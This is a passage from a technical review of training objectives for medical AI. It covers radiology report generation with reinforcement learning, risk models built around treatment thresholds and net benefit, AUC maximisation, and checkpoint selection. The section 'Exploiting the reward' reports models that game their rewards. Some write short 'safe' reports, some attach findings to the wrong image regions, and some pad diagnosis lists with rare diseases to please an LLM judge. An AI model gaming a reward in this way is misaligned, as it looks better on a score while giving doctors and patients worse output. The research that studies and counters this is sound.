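| Metric | What it compares | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Short runs of words | 0.35 |
| ROUGE-L | Longest shared sequence of words | 0.56 |
| RadGraph F1 | Findings and their relations | 0.57 |
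| RadCliQ | Mix of word-based and clinical measures | 0.61 |
| GREEN | Matched findings and significant errors | 0.63 |

The comparison did not include CheXbert F1 on its own. BLEU was clearly the worst, but the confidence intervals of the other four overlap, and ROUGE-L, which uses no medical knowledge, did about as well as RadGraph F1. In a second test, two radiologists chose between pairs of reports. When they agreed, GREEN scored their preferred report higher 62% of the time, with a confidence interval from 49% to 75%, so the result could be due to chance. The radiologists' counts of significant errors differed from each other by 0.83 per report on average, while the counts from GREEN's language model differed from theirs by 1.02.

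### Training on a score that has no gradient

None of these scores is differentiable with respect to the network's weights, because the network has to choose actual words before a program can score them. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by comparing several attempts. Most recent work uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which works as follows:

1. The model writes several reports for the same X-ray, typically 8 or 16, picking each word at random according to its probabilities.
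2. A program scores each report against the radiologist's. This score is the reward, R.
3. The program compares each reward with the others for that X-ray: A = (R − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.
4. Training makes the words of a report more probable if its A is positive and less probable if its A is negative.
5. The cycle repeats with other X-rays and new reports.

Leaving out some safeguards, step 4 minimises

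L = −(1/G) · Σ Aᵢ · log p(report i)

where G is the number of reports. The logarithm is the same sum over words as in next-word training, but now the words are the model's own, and A decides how strongly and in which direction to push. The gradient passes only through the model's probabilities. The rewards enter as fixed numbers, so nobody has to differentiate CheXbert or a language model.

Suppose four reports earn rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. Their A values are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so training favours the fourth report over the first and ignores the other two. If all the rewards are equal, the model learns nothing from that X-ray. This happened for 35.5% of X-rays in an experiment in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026).

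Every word in a report receives the same A, including words in stock phrases. Lu and colleagues gave more weight to words that strongly affected CheXbert's output, which raised the CheXbert F1 score from 0.507 to 0.516. Most teams also add a penalty for drifting too far from the model that next-word training produced. When Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026) removed this penalty in *REVA-PO*, the rewards soon fell towards zero.

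### Gains over next-word training

Miura and colleagues rewarded factual completeness and consistency in 2021, and Delbrouck and colleagues rewarded agreement in the findings RadGraph extracts in 2022. Guo and colleagues explain that most early systems sampled only one report per X-ray, which makes the gradient noisy. R2GenRL, a 2022 system that rewarded word overlap, had a CheXbert F1 score of 0.292 in Lu and colleagues' comparison, hardly better than the 0.276 of an older network trained to predict the next word. In 2024 Zhou and colleagues used a clinical reward, but according to *HERO* (2026), their algorithm needed a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO replaces that network with the average in step 3.

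Two larger projects followed. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on more than a million pairs of images and text, then rewarded it for a better RadCliQ score. In *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a similar mix of rewards and later added a reward for fewer errors, as counted by a language model. The table compares models before and after reinforcement learning on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. Scores are in percent. Because the studies prepared the data differently, only comparisons within a row are fair.

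| Study | Reward | Score | Next-word training | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundersen and colleagues | RadCliQ | RadGraph F1 | 19.0 | 25.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | Mix similar to RadCliQ | RadGraph F1 | 23.6 | 26.7 |
| Lu and colleagues | CheXbert F1, later with BLEU-2 | CheXbert F1 | 38.5 | 51.6 |
| Guo and colleagues | BLEU-4 | RadGraph F1 | 22.0 | 24.6 |
| Musinguzi and colleagues | RadGraph F1 and location of findings | RadGraph F1 | 20.4 | 27.9 |

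Reinforcement learning seems to work best as a second stage, after next-word training on reports. When Liu and colleagues used it without that first stage, RadGraph F1 was 19.8%, below the 23.6% for next-word training alone.

Some of these gains are probably overstated. Lu and colleagues kept the language part of their model frozen during next-word training and adjusted it only during reinforcement learning, so their baseline was weak. Another team's next-word model, the best in their comparison, scored 50.5%, just below their 51.6%. Musinguzi and colleagues used 74,000 annotated examples for reinforcement learning but only 13,000 in the preceding stage. Liu and colleagues gave the combined model two extra passes through the data without testing the effect of two more passes of next-word training. Reinforcement learning also takes much more computing time. For Musinguzi and colleagues it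 took 35 hours, compared with 4.5 hours for both next-word stages on the same kind of hardware.

### Scores outside the reward

Metrics that were not part of the reward are a better test of these gains. Gundersen and colleagues kept GREEN out of their main reward and also trained the same model on other rewards:

| Reward | GREEN | CheXbert F1 | RadGraph F1 | Characters per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
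| None (next-word training only) | 29.1 | 49.0 | 19.0 | 207 |
| RadCliQ | 32.7 | 57.0 | 25.8 | 171 |
| GLEU (word overlap) | 33.7 | 56.0 | 25.3 | 209 |
| RadGraph F1 | 23.5 | 34.1 | 20.1 | 93 |

Training with RadCliQ as the reward raised RadGraph F1, which is part of RadCliQ, by 36%, and GREEN, which is not, by 12%. The gain in GREEN is unlikely to be an effect of length, since GREEN tends to favour longer reports and the generated reports became shorter.

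The third row is evidence against the idea that the reward has to be clinical. GLEU, a relative of BLEU, only compares words, yet training on it improved the clinical scores about as much as training on RadCliQ did. Similarly, Guo and colleagues raised the F1 score for disease labels from 0.474 to 0.506 by training on BLEU-4, although they chose the checkpoint partly by RadGraph F1. Much of the benefit may come from scoring whole reports that the model wrote itself, regardless of which metric is used.

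A model rewarded for a narrow clinical score can also do poorly on other measures of report quality. Lu and colleagues trained one model on all their data and another on a selected fifth of it. Both reached a CheXbert F1 score of 0.516, but the first had a GREEN score of 0.311 and the second 0.258. EKAGen, an older model trained to predict the next word, had a higher GREEN score than the second model, 0.282, with a CheXbert F1 score of only 0.397. When Lu and colleagues rewarded CheXbert F1 alone, BLEU-4 was 0.046, about half its value after next-word training. Adding a small reward for wording in a second phase restored BLEU-4 without lowering the F1 score.

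Models with equal F1 scores can also make different kinds of mistakes. The model trained on all the data had a precision of 0.519 and a recall of 0.576. The other had a precision of 0.493 and a recall of 0.614, so it missed fewer findings but raised more false alarms. *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation via Hybrid Natural Language and Clinical* (2026) proposes a setting that lets users shift the balance between precision and recall when the model writes a report, so a clinic doesn't have to accept the balance built into the F1 score.

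### Exploiting the reward

The last row of the table by Gundersen and colleagues shows a model exploiting its reward. After training on RadGraph F1, its reports were less than half as long as before. RadGraph F1 rose by about one point, but CheXbert F1 fell by 15 points and GREEN by almost 6. RadGraph F1 probably rose because a report limited to a few safe statements contains few errors, which keeps precision high. The reward was a different version of RadGraph F1 from the one in the table, which may be why training on RadCliQ raised the tabulated score more.

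Musinguzi and colleagues found two other shortcuts. Their model lists regions of the chest, draws a box around each and describes it, then writes the report. When they rewarded only the position of the boxes, the model placed them well but gave the same findings for different regions. When they rewarded only the descriptions, the model could receive the reward for a correct finding attached to the wrong part of the image. With this second reward alone, RadGraph F1 was 20.3%, slightly lower than the 21.2% for a model trained with neither reward. To prevent this, they counted a description only if its box had a Jaccard index above 0.25 with the correct box, and the score rose to 23.7%. Requiring an index of 0.5 lowered it to 20.2%, because too few early attempts received any reward.

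Language models used as judges have weaknesses too. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that learned to add rare diseases to every patient's list of possible diagnoses, because this occasionally earned points. The judge also favoured vague diagnoses that could match many diseases. The researchers penalised contradictions and answers that matched most of the diagnoses doctors had considered and rejected. For X-ray reports, Liu and colleagues found that using only a language model's reward gave a score of 0.77 on the inverse of RadCliQ, where higher is better, compared with 1.23 for their full method.

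Next-word training can also produce shortcuts. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026), a model filled in a checklist of 12 findings to help check the sentences of a report. When the loss covered only the findings those sentences addressed, the model marked all 12 as present in every record.

### Adding clinical terms to cross-entropy

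Some researchers keep cross-entropy and add differentiable terms for clinical content, which avoids sampling and scoring reports during training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Supervised Hierarchical Clinical Alignment for Radiology Report Generation with Large Language Models*, used the same 14 categories as CheXbert. For each category, extra layers summarise the evidence in the image and in the radiologist's report. The added loss makes the two summaries for one patient more similar to each other than to those of other patients. A softer version of the loss allows for patients who share a finding, whose summaries should be alike. Further terms do the same for the whole image and report. The extra layers are used only during training, so they don't slow the finished model.

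With these terms, RadCliQ improved from 1.221 to 1.145 on MIMIC-CXR and BLEU-4 rose from 0.126 to 0.143. GREEN was 0.323, compared with 0.300 for a larger model trained on cross-entropy alone. Gundersen and colleagues improved RadCliQ more with reinforcement learning, from 1.14 to 0.86, but the two teams used different models and test data.

The results for individual diseases are less encouraging. Li and colleagues measured how well the generated reports separated patients with and without each disease. The AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing, rose from 0.523 to 0.572 for pneumonia and from 0.545 to 0.551 for pneumothorax. The added terms therefore did little to prevent a missing or misplaced "no".

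### Radiologists' ratings

Liu and colleagues asked four radiologists to rate reports from their model UniRG-CXR and from three other models. The radiologists saw the X-rays, so they could judge each report against the image as well as count errors. The table also gives an automatic score, the inverse of RadCliQ, from a separate set of 11,815 examinations at other US facilities.

| Model | Overall rating (1 to 5) | Significant false findings | Significant omissions | Inverse RadCliQ |
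|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniRG-CXR | 3.92 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 3.77 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| MedVersa | 3.56 | 0.43 | 1.18 | 0.89 |
| MedGemma | 3.41 | 0.53 | 1.28 | 0.92 |

UniRG-CXR came first on every measure, so exploiting the reward does not fully explain its automatic scores. Its clearest advantage was that it reported fewer false findings. But GPT-5, a general-purpose model, had the lowest automatic score and the second-highest rating. It probably phrases reports differently from the radiologists who wrote the references, which lowers its RadCliQ result but matters less to a reader who has the X-ray. Part of UniRG-CXR's large lead over GPT-5 on RadCliQ may therefore reflect style.

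The radiologists agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.54 between their ratings. They also did not rate a version of UniRG-CXR trained only to predict the next word, so their ratings cannot show how much of UniRG-CXR's advantage came from reinforcement learning.

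## Deciding whom to treat from a predicted risk

Doctors often decide whether to treat a patient by estimating the patient's risk. Under UK guidelines, for example, clinicians should consider a statin when the risk of cardiovascular disease reaches 10%. Researchers usually train risk models on cross-entropy, which doesn't account for such thresholds. There is a strong argument that it doesn't need to. A 2026 test of a loss built around the threshold mostly supports that argument, although the models were not deep networks and most of the data were not medical. Researchers have also trained image networks to maximise the AUC, which raised the AUC on several tasks, but the AUC also ignores how serious different errors are.

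### Why cross-entropy may be enough

Suppose a patient's true risk is q and the model predicts p. The average cross-entropy over many such patients is given by the usual formula with q in place of y. Its slope with respect to p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is zero only when p equals q. For a true risk of 10%, the average loss is 0.325 if the model predicts 10%, 0.346 if it predicts 5% and 0.362 if it predicts 20%. Cross-entropy is a strictly proper scoring rule because predicting the true risk gives a lower average loss than any other prediction.

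A doctor who knows the true risks can make any trade-off between the two kinds of error. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who would otherwise have the event, and H the harm of treating one who would not. Treatment does more good than harm on average if q · B is greater than (1 − q) · H, which means that

q > H/(H + B)

If the benefit of treating someone who has the disease is nine times the harm of treating someone who doesn't, the risk threshold for treatment is 10%. A threshold of 5% implies that leaving the disease untreated is 19 times as bad as treating someone needlessly, as *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains.

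Doctors can find their threshold without putting numbers on B and H. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (2016) suggests asking how many patients they would send for a biopsy to find one cancer. An answer of ten implies a threshold of 10%. Doctors can also calculate the threshold from a treatment's effect. At a breast unit in Cambridge, clinicians discuss chemotherapy if it would raise a patient's chance of surviving ten years by 3 percentage points, and recommend it above 5 points. In *Tailored Bayes* (2021), Karapanagiotis, Benedetto and colleagues assumed that chemotherapy reduces the ten-year risk of death by 22%, so these rules correspond to risk thresholds of about 14% (3/0.22) and 23% (5/0.22).

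A team can leave all of these numbers out of the loss and train one model on cross-entropy. Each clinic can then set its own threshold and change it later without retraining. For AI that reads mammograms, *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds* proposes choosing the threshold after training.

The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to represent the true risks, that the training data are sufficient to find them, and that the predictions are still calibrated for the patients the clinic treats. If any of these assumptions fails, a low cross-entropy no longer guarantees good decisions.

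### Net benefit

To see how much a failure matters, researchers need a measure of the decisions themselves. Net benefit is the share of patients who are true positives minus the share who are false positives, with the false positives weighted by the harm of needless treatment:

NB = TP/n − (FP/n) · t/(1 − t)

Here t is the threshold, n is the number of patients, and TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. At a threshold of 10%, the weight is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. If a model flags 80 true positives and 180 false positives among 1,000 patients, its net benefit is 0.08 − 0.18/9, or 0.06. Flagging 60 true positives and no false positives among 1,000 patients would give the same net benefit.

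A model should also have a higher net benefit than treating everyone or treating no one. Treating no one always has a net benefit of zero. If 100 of the 1,000 patients would have the event, treating everyone gives 0.1 − 0.9/9, which is also zero. The table adds a second, more cautious model and shows the results if a clinic sets the threshold at 5%, assuming for simplicity that each model still flags the same patients.

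| | True positives | False positives | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 80 | 180 | 0.060 | 0.071 |
| Second model | 70 | 60 | 0.063 | 0.067 |
| Treat everyone | 100 | 900 | 0 | 0.053 |

The second model is better at a threshold of 10%, and the first is better at 5%. Researchers therefore often plot net benefit over a range of thresholds in a decision curve.

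Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2024), in *The continuous net benefit*, rescaled the net benefit in these curves to TP/t − FP/(1 − t), where TP and FP are shares of all patients. They showed that summing this quantity over every threshold t from 0 to 1, with equal weights, ranks models exactly as cross-entropy does. Training on cross-entropy therefore gives equal weight to all thresholds, including those no clinic would use.

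For a patient who goes on to have the event, raising the prediction from 0.60 to 0.80 lowers the cross-entropy by 0.29, but with a treatment threshold of 0.10 the patient would be treated either way. For another such patient, raising the prediction from 0.08 to 0.12 lowers the cross-entropy by 0.41 and changes the decision. A model that can represent the true risks can predict both accurately, but one that cannot may improve the first prediction while making the second worse. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues showed that squared error, by contrast, gives the most weight to thresholds near 0.5, whereas most clinical thresholds are closer to 0 or 1.

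### When the predicted risks are wrong

Logistic regression, the most common risk model, adds up a patient's characteristics with a weight for each and converts the total into a probability. Suppose it uses only age, and the patients fall into three equally large age groups with true risks of 6%, 6% and 40%, from youngest to oldest. The predicted risk can only rise smoothly with age, so training on cross-entropy gives predictions of about 3%, 12% and 37%. At a threshold of 10%, doctors would treat the middle group needlessly. The net benefit would be 0.096, compared with 0.111 for treating only the oldest group.

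Raising the cut-off to 13% would correct this mistake because the model still ranks the groups sensibly. With two or more variables, the ranking can also be wrong. Karapanagiotis and colleagues simulated patients with two characteristics, x₁ and x₂, whose true risk was x₂/(x₁ + x₂). When x₂ is plotted against x₁, patients with a true risk of 50% lie on a line with a slope of 1, and those with a true risk of 30% lie on a line with a slope of 0.43. In logistic regression, the lines for different predicted risks are always parallel. The fitted model's lines had roughly the slope of the 50% line, which is wrong for a clinic with a threshold of 30%. Changing the cut-off can't correct this because it moves the line without changing its slope.

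Their remedy keeps cross-entropy but concentrates it near the threshold. They first estimate each patient's risk with an ordinary model, then fit a second model in which each patient has the weight

w = exp(−λ · (estimated risk − t)²)

With λ = 10 and a threshold of 15%, a patient with an estimated risk of 20% has a weight of 0.98, and one with an estimated risk of 60% has a weight of 0.13. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy, so choosing λ by cross-validation can remove the weighting if it doesn't help.

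They trained this model to predict ten-year mortality in 4,718 breast cancer patients and tested it on 3,810 others. At a threshold of 15%, where its gain was largest, it found 3.6 more true positives per 1,000 patients than standard logistic regression for the same number of unnecessary treatments. In heart surgery patients, it beat the standard model at the 10% threshold but not at 20%. The improvements are modest, but they come from medical data and thresholds that clinicians use.

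Too little data causes a different problem, and a new loss cannot supply the missing information. Suppose 50 patients in the training data share a true risk of 8%. By chance, six or more of them will have the event about one time in five, and a flexible model could then learn a risk of 12% or more for the group. Training with a loss based on net benefit would lead to the same mistake, because treating these 50 patients would raise net benefit in the training data.

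Models are often poorly calibrated when a hospital uses them on new patients. If a model predicts twice the true risk, doctors using a 10% threshold will treat everyone whose true risk is above 5%. The hospital can correct the predictions with its own data. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) suggests plotting a model's decision curve beside the best curve that recalibration could achieve. The gap between them shows how much recalibration could help before anyone retrains the model. *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, 2022) recommends concentrating on calibrated models that predict well for all patient groups.

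Few teams measure the harm poor calibration does in practice. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of machine learning in heart surgery, reports that decision curves are still rare in that field. In the studies that included them, such as a comparison on a large national database, machine learning models had a modest advantage over established risk scores.

Of the three failures, a model that is too simple therefore gives a new loss the best chance to help.

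### Weighting errors during training

Many teams already put the costs of errors into training by multiplying the loss for patients with the disease, as in the example of a missed cancer that counted ten times. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, tested this with deep networks that classify chest X-rays. In one version, the loss gave a chosen finding, such as pneumonia, 99 times the weight of any other. In the other, they trained the network on ordinary cross-entropy and applied the weights to its predictions afterwards. For a yes-or-no question, this adjustment turns a predicted risk q into

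99q/(99q + 1 − q)

They judged both versions by the weighted loss, where lower is better, and by a weighted score for the final classifications, where higher is better. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Finding with extra weight | Weighted loss, weights in training | Weighted loss, weights afterwards | Classification score, weights in training | Classification score, weights afterwards |
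|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |

After the adjustment, the networks trained on ordinary cross-entropy had a lower weighted loss for all four findings than the networks trained on the weighted loss itself. The final classifications improved for two findings and stayed the same for the other two. Without the adjustment, the networks trained on ordinary cross-entropy had a higher weighted loss than those trained with weights.

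Autor and colleagues explain the result by arguing that weighting changes how much a network can reduce its loss by learning to tell patients apart. With a weight of 99, the best output is 0.92 for a patient with a 10% risk and 0.99 for one with a 50% risk, so the network can achieve a fairly low loss by giving both a high number. If half the patients have each risk, learning to distinguish them reduces ordinary cross-entropy by 17% but the weighted version by only 11%. The effect can reverse at very low or very high risks, so weighting might still help on some tasks.

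This is good evidence from deep networks and medical images for choosing the trade-off after training. It does not show whether training on net benefit would help, because weighted cross-entropy still rewards accurate probabilities at every threshold.

### Training on net benefit itself

In *Hypothesis*, Vickers, Hollingsworth and colleagues (2025) proposed that training on net benefit would sometimes lead to better clinical decisions than training on squared error or another unweighted loss. They cited some preliminary evidence and called for research to identify when it would help.

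Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*, carried out such a test. Like other metrics based on counting, net benefit has no useful gradient, so they replaced the threshold with a sigmoid:

smooth NB = (1/n) · Σ S(pᵢ) · [yᵢ − (1 − yᵢ) · t/(1 − t)]

Here S is the sigmoid centred on the threshold t with steepness k, pᵢ is the predicted risk for patient i, and yᵢ is 1 if the patient had the event and 0 if not. Training maximises the sum. At a threshold of 10%, each patient who had the event adds at most 1 to the sum, and each patient who did not subtracts at most one ninth.

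The sigmoid is nearly flat far from the threshold, and the formula can have several peaks, so training from random weights could easily get stuck. Gorgels and colleagues therefore started from a model already trained on cross-entropy. They then trained on smooth net benefit with k = 1, 4 and 10 in turn and kept the version with the best real net benefit.

Even the steepest of these curves approximates the decision only loosely at low thresholds. With k = 10 and a threshold of 10%, a patient with a predicted risk of zero still counts as 0.27 of a treated patient, and one with a predicted risk of 20% counts as 0.73. Training can therefore raise the smooth version without changing any decision, by moving predictions already on the correct side of the threshold.

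Training with the new loss also no longer encourages accurate probabilities. Real net benefit is a proper scoring rule, since no prediction beats the true risk, but it is not strictly proper, because other predictions can do equally well. At a threshold of 10%, for example, predictions of 11% and 90% are equally good for a patient whose true risk is 30%. The smooth version gives the 90% prediction a higher expected value. That value keeps rising as the prediction moves towards 1 if the true risk is above the threshold, or towards 0 if it is below. Soft Dice also pushes predictions for uncertain voxels towards 0 or 1. A clinic that later changed its threshold might have to retrain the model.

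### Heart disease and 44 benchmark datasets

Gorgels and colleagues tested logistic regression, generalised additive models and XGBoost. Generalised additive models fit a smooth curve for each variable. XGBoost combines many small decision trees and can represent much more complicated patterns.

Their medical example was the Framingham study, in which 630 of 3,781 people developed coronary heart disease within 15 years. They used thresholds of 5%, 10% and 20%, and averaged net benefit over a narrow band around each. The new loss improved none of the three models at any threshold. For logistic regression at 10%, net benefit fell from 0.0967 to 0.0948, equivalent to about two fewer true positives per 1,000 people. At 5% there was little room for any loss to make a difference, since treating everyone would have given a net benefit of about 0.123 and the best models reached 0.127.

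The larger test used 44 datasets from TabZilla, a benchmark collection of tabular data. Gorgels and colleagues set the threshold at the share of positive cases in each dataset. If that share was below 40% or above 60%, they also tested a threshold of 100% minus the share, such as 80% for a dataset with 20% positive cases. This gave 72 combinations of dataset and threshold. They dropped 13 in which logistic regression was either useless or almost perfect with both losses. To make the rest comparable, they divided net benefit by the share of positive cases, so that a perfect model scores 1.

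| Model | Cross-entropy | Smooth net benefit | Cross-entropy, then rescaled near the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.5669 | 0.5765 | 0.5718 |
| Additive models | 0.5921 | 0.5625 | 0.5885 |
| XGBoost | 0.6745 | 0.6723 to 0.6735 | 0.6535 |

Logistic regression gained 0.0096, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0001 to 0.0193, which just includes zero. The interval may be slightly too narrow because many datasets appear twice. The new loss was clearly better in 19 of the 59 combinations and clearly worse in 3, with no clear difference in the other 37.

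Additive models lost 0.0296 on average, though the interval also includes zero. Overfitting may explain the fall, since the researchers chose the final version of these models by its net benefit on the training data. XGBoost did slightly worse with all three ways of applying the new loss.

The last column shows a simpler alternative, temperature scaling fitted only to patients with predictions near the threshold. For logistic regression, it achieved about half the gain of the new loss, though the interval for its gain also includes zero. It lowered the results of the other two models.

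Switching from logistic regression to XGBoost, with both trained on cross-entropy, raised the score by 0.108, about eleven times the gain from the new loss. A team that wants better decisions and has enough data should probably try a more flexible model before changing the loss.

### Why simple models have more to gain

A logistic regression cannot fit every part of a complicated pattern, and the choice of loss determines which parts it fits well. Gorgels and colleagues illustrate this with a single variable. As it increases, the log-odds of the outcome rise gently and then steeply. A more flexible model could fit both parts, but logistic regression fits one straight line. Training with cross-entropy produces a line that compromises between the two parts, whereas a loss aimed at one threshold can fit the part where the treatment decision changes. In their example, the compromise raised net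 benefit by 0.036 and the best line for the threshold raised it by 0.063.

If this explanation is right, the new loss should help logistic regression most on datasets where XGBoost has a large advantage, since that advantage suggests a pattern too complicated for a straight line. Across 43 datasets, Gorgels and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between the gain from the new loss and the gain from XGBoost, after adjusting for the number of patients and variables. Both gains are measured against the same logistic regression, so a score that was low by chance would inflate both and create a false correlation. They avoided this by measuring the two gains on separate parts of the data, and swapping the parts gave almost the same result.

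The advantage disappeared in a further test with training sets as small as 200 positive and 200 negative cases, and many hospital datasets are no larger. Logistic regression scored 0.5542 with cross-entropy and 0.5505 with the new loss, while XGBoost still reached 0.6006.

One result suggests that flexibility is not the whole explanation. In simulations by Karapanagiotis and colleagues where 10% or 30% of patients had the disease, their weighted logistic regression did at least as well as a flexible model made of many decision trees. Their method still trains on cross-entropy near the threshold, so it may avoid some of the difficulties of smoothing net benefit.

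Gorgels and colleagues tested no deep networks, and most of their data were not medical. They chose the benchmark thresholds from the data, not from the consequences of any treatment. Deep networks are highly flexible, so by the same reasoning they should gain little, and the chest X-ray experiment supports this prediction. But these networks are often overconfident and may have few positive cases to learn from, so a direct test on medical images could give a different result.

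### A points score that maximises net benefit

A model can also be trained on net benefit without smoothing. In *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, Chi and Birbil (2026) built scores that a doctor could add up by hand, with a whole number of points for each characteristic. Because the points can take only a limited set of values, an optimisation program can search for the combination with the highest actual net benefit without needing a gradient. The program maximised the average net benefit over ten thresholds from 0% to 90%, with a small penalty for each characteristic used.

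Chi and Birbil compared the method with seven others, including logistic regression and XGBoost, on eight public datasets. Four were medical, with 303 to 961 patients each: two on breast tumours, one on survival after breast cancer surgery and one on heart disease. The new scores did not differ significantly from the existing methods in net benefit or AUC. They were significantly better calibrated than XGBoost and than LASSO, a form of logistic regression that drops less useful variables. This may be partly due to a correction that Chi and Birbil applied to their own scores after training.

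This result makes it less likely that the loose sigmoid alone explains why Gorgels and colleagues found so little gain. But eight datasets are too few to detect a small improvement, and on several of them the program reached its time limit before proving that it had found the best score. Averaging over ten thresholds also removes much of the intended focus, because a clinic that treats at a 10% risk gains nothing from better decisions at 80%. For such a clinic, the method's main advantage is a short, readable score that performs about as well as more complicated models.

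### Training image networks to maximise AUC

Researchers who classify medical images usually compare networks by AUC, so some train on a surrogate for it. A simple surrogate pairs a patient who has the disease with one who doesn't, and penalises the squared difference between 1 and the gap in their scores. A gap of 2 has the same penalty as a gap of 0, so training has the unwanted effect of pulling together the scores of patients whom the network already separates well.

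Yuan, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Large-scale Robust Deep AUC Maximization*, removed part of this penalty. Their loss is

L = V₁ + V₀ + max(0, m − a + b)²

where V₁ and V₀ are the variances of the scores among patients with and without the disease, a and b are the two average scores, and m is the desired gap between them. Once the averages are at least m apart, the last term is zero and no longer pushes them together or apart. The formula also avoids comparing every pair, which would take too long with hundreds of thousands of images.

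Training on this loss from the start did not work well on difficult medical tasks. Yuan and colleagues suspected that the network learned poorer image features from it than from cross-entropy, so they trained on cross-entropy first, replaced the last layer's weights with random ones, and continued with the new loss. The table shows the AUC on test images.

| Task | Positive training images | Cross-entropy | AUC loss |
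|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, skin photographs | 7.1% | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Breast cancer, mammograms | 13% | 0.939 | 0.954 |
| Tumour in lymph node tissue | 1% | 0.839 | 0.890 |

The gain was largest where positive images were rarest, although the researchers had created that imbalance by removing positive images from a balanced dataset. They also entered CheXpert, a competition in reading chest X-rays, and took first place in August 2020 with an average AUC of 0.9305. The runner-up, a model trained on cross-entropy, scored 0.9299.

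The improvements may not all come from targeting the AUC. The networks with the new loss had extra training after the cross-entropy stage. For melanoma, they had 35 more passes through the data, while the cross-entropy network had 16 in total. On mammograms, focal loss, a version of cross-entropy that gives more weight to difficult images, reached 0.950, about two thirds of the gain. The benefit also depends on the surrogate and the task, since the smoothed AUC of Tsoi and colleagues did worse than cross-entropy.

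A higher AUC does not necessarily mean better treatment decisions. The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so halving every predicted risk leaves it unchanged. At a treatment threshold of 10%, however, doctors would no longer treat patients whose original predicted risk was between 10% and 20%. Suppose this reduced the first model's true positives in the net benefit example from 80 to 50 and its false positives from 180 to 60. Its net benefit would fall from 0.060 to 0.043.

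The AUC also leaves out the harm of a missed disease or a needless treatment. If the two models in that example give only yes-or-no answers, their AUCs are 0.80 and 0.82. The second model ranks higher whatever the clinic's threshold, but a clinic with a threshold of 5% would do better with the first. For versions of the two measures calculated at a fixed set of thresholds, Chi and Birbil proved that a high average net benefit guarantees a correspondingly high AUC, but the reverse does not hold.

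A network trained to maximise AUC produces scores that are not probabilities, and its loss penalises differences in score among patients with the disease even if their true risks differ. Before a clinic can use a risk threshold, the team could either convert the scores into risks using separate data or keep cross-entropy in the loss during training. *DynaTCR*, a model that predicts which targets immune cells will recognise, combines the two losses, using the AUC part to improve the ranking and the cross-entropy part to improve the probabilities.

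## Choosing when to stop training: twin pregnancies and clotted blood samples

A team can bring a clinical goal into a model without changing its training loss, by using that goal to choose among the versions of the model that training produces. Teams usually pick the version with the lowest validation loss, but any number that ranks the versions would work, including one with no gradient. Delahunt and colleagues replaced validation loss with clinical metrics in two projects, and both times a different model ranked best. They judged the models on the same data they had used to choose them, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. In a later test on separate data, choosing by the target metric usually worked well after training had finished, but often worked badly when the metric was also used to decide when to stop training.

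### Why validation loss is the usual rule

An epoch is one pass through the training data. Saving a network after each of 40 epochs gives 40 checkpoints, and the last is not always the best, because a network eventually starts to memorise its training examples. Teams usually guard against this by computing the loss on the validation set after every epoch. If this validation loss begins to rise, they go back to the checkpoint where it was lowest. They often also use the validation loss to choose hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate.

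Choosing by validation loss is easier because, as Delahunt and colleagues point out, frameworks such as PyTorch apply the training loss to the validation set automatically. To choose by a clinical metric, the team has to save the model's score for every patient after each epoch, or run all the checkpoints on the validation set later, and then write code to calculate the metric. Gorgels and colleagues used a clinical metric, keeping the version of each model with the best net benefit.

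### Clotted blood: scoring videos or patients

The first project was about *Loa loa*, a parasitic worm found in Central and West Africa. A drug for river blindness can cause severe brain complications in people with many *Loa loa* larvae in their blood, so health workers test people first and withhold the drug from those at risk. One testing device films fresh blood in a thin tube, and its software looks for moving larvae. If the blood clots before filming, the larvae cannot move, and the device may miss a dangerous infection. Delahunt and colleagues therefore needed a classifier to flag clotted samples.

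The device takes seven videos along the tube. A support vector machine, a type of classifier older than deep learning, scores one still frame from each video. The classifier learns from single frames, but the health worker needs one answer per patient, so a rule takes the Nth of the seven scores as the patient's score, where N is one of the hyperparameters.

A model can improve on one level while getting worse on the other. Suppose there are ten clotted and ten normal samples, and the rule takes the third-highest score. The table compares two groups of settings. A frame scores "too low" if its score is lower than that of every normal frame.

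| Errors | AUC over frames | AUC over patients |
|---|---|---|
| All seven frames of one clotted sample score too low | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Two frames of every clotted sample score too low | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The second group looks much worse frame by frame but separates the patients perfectly.

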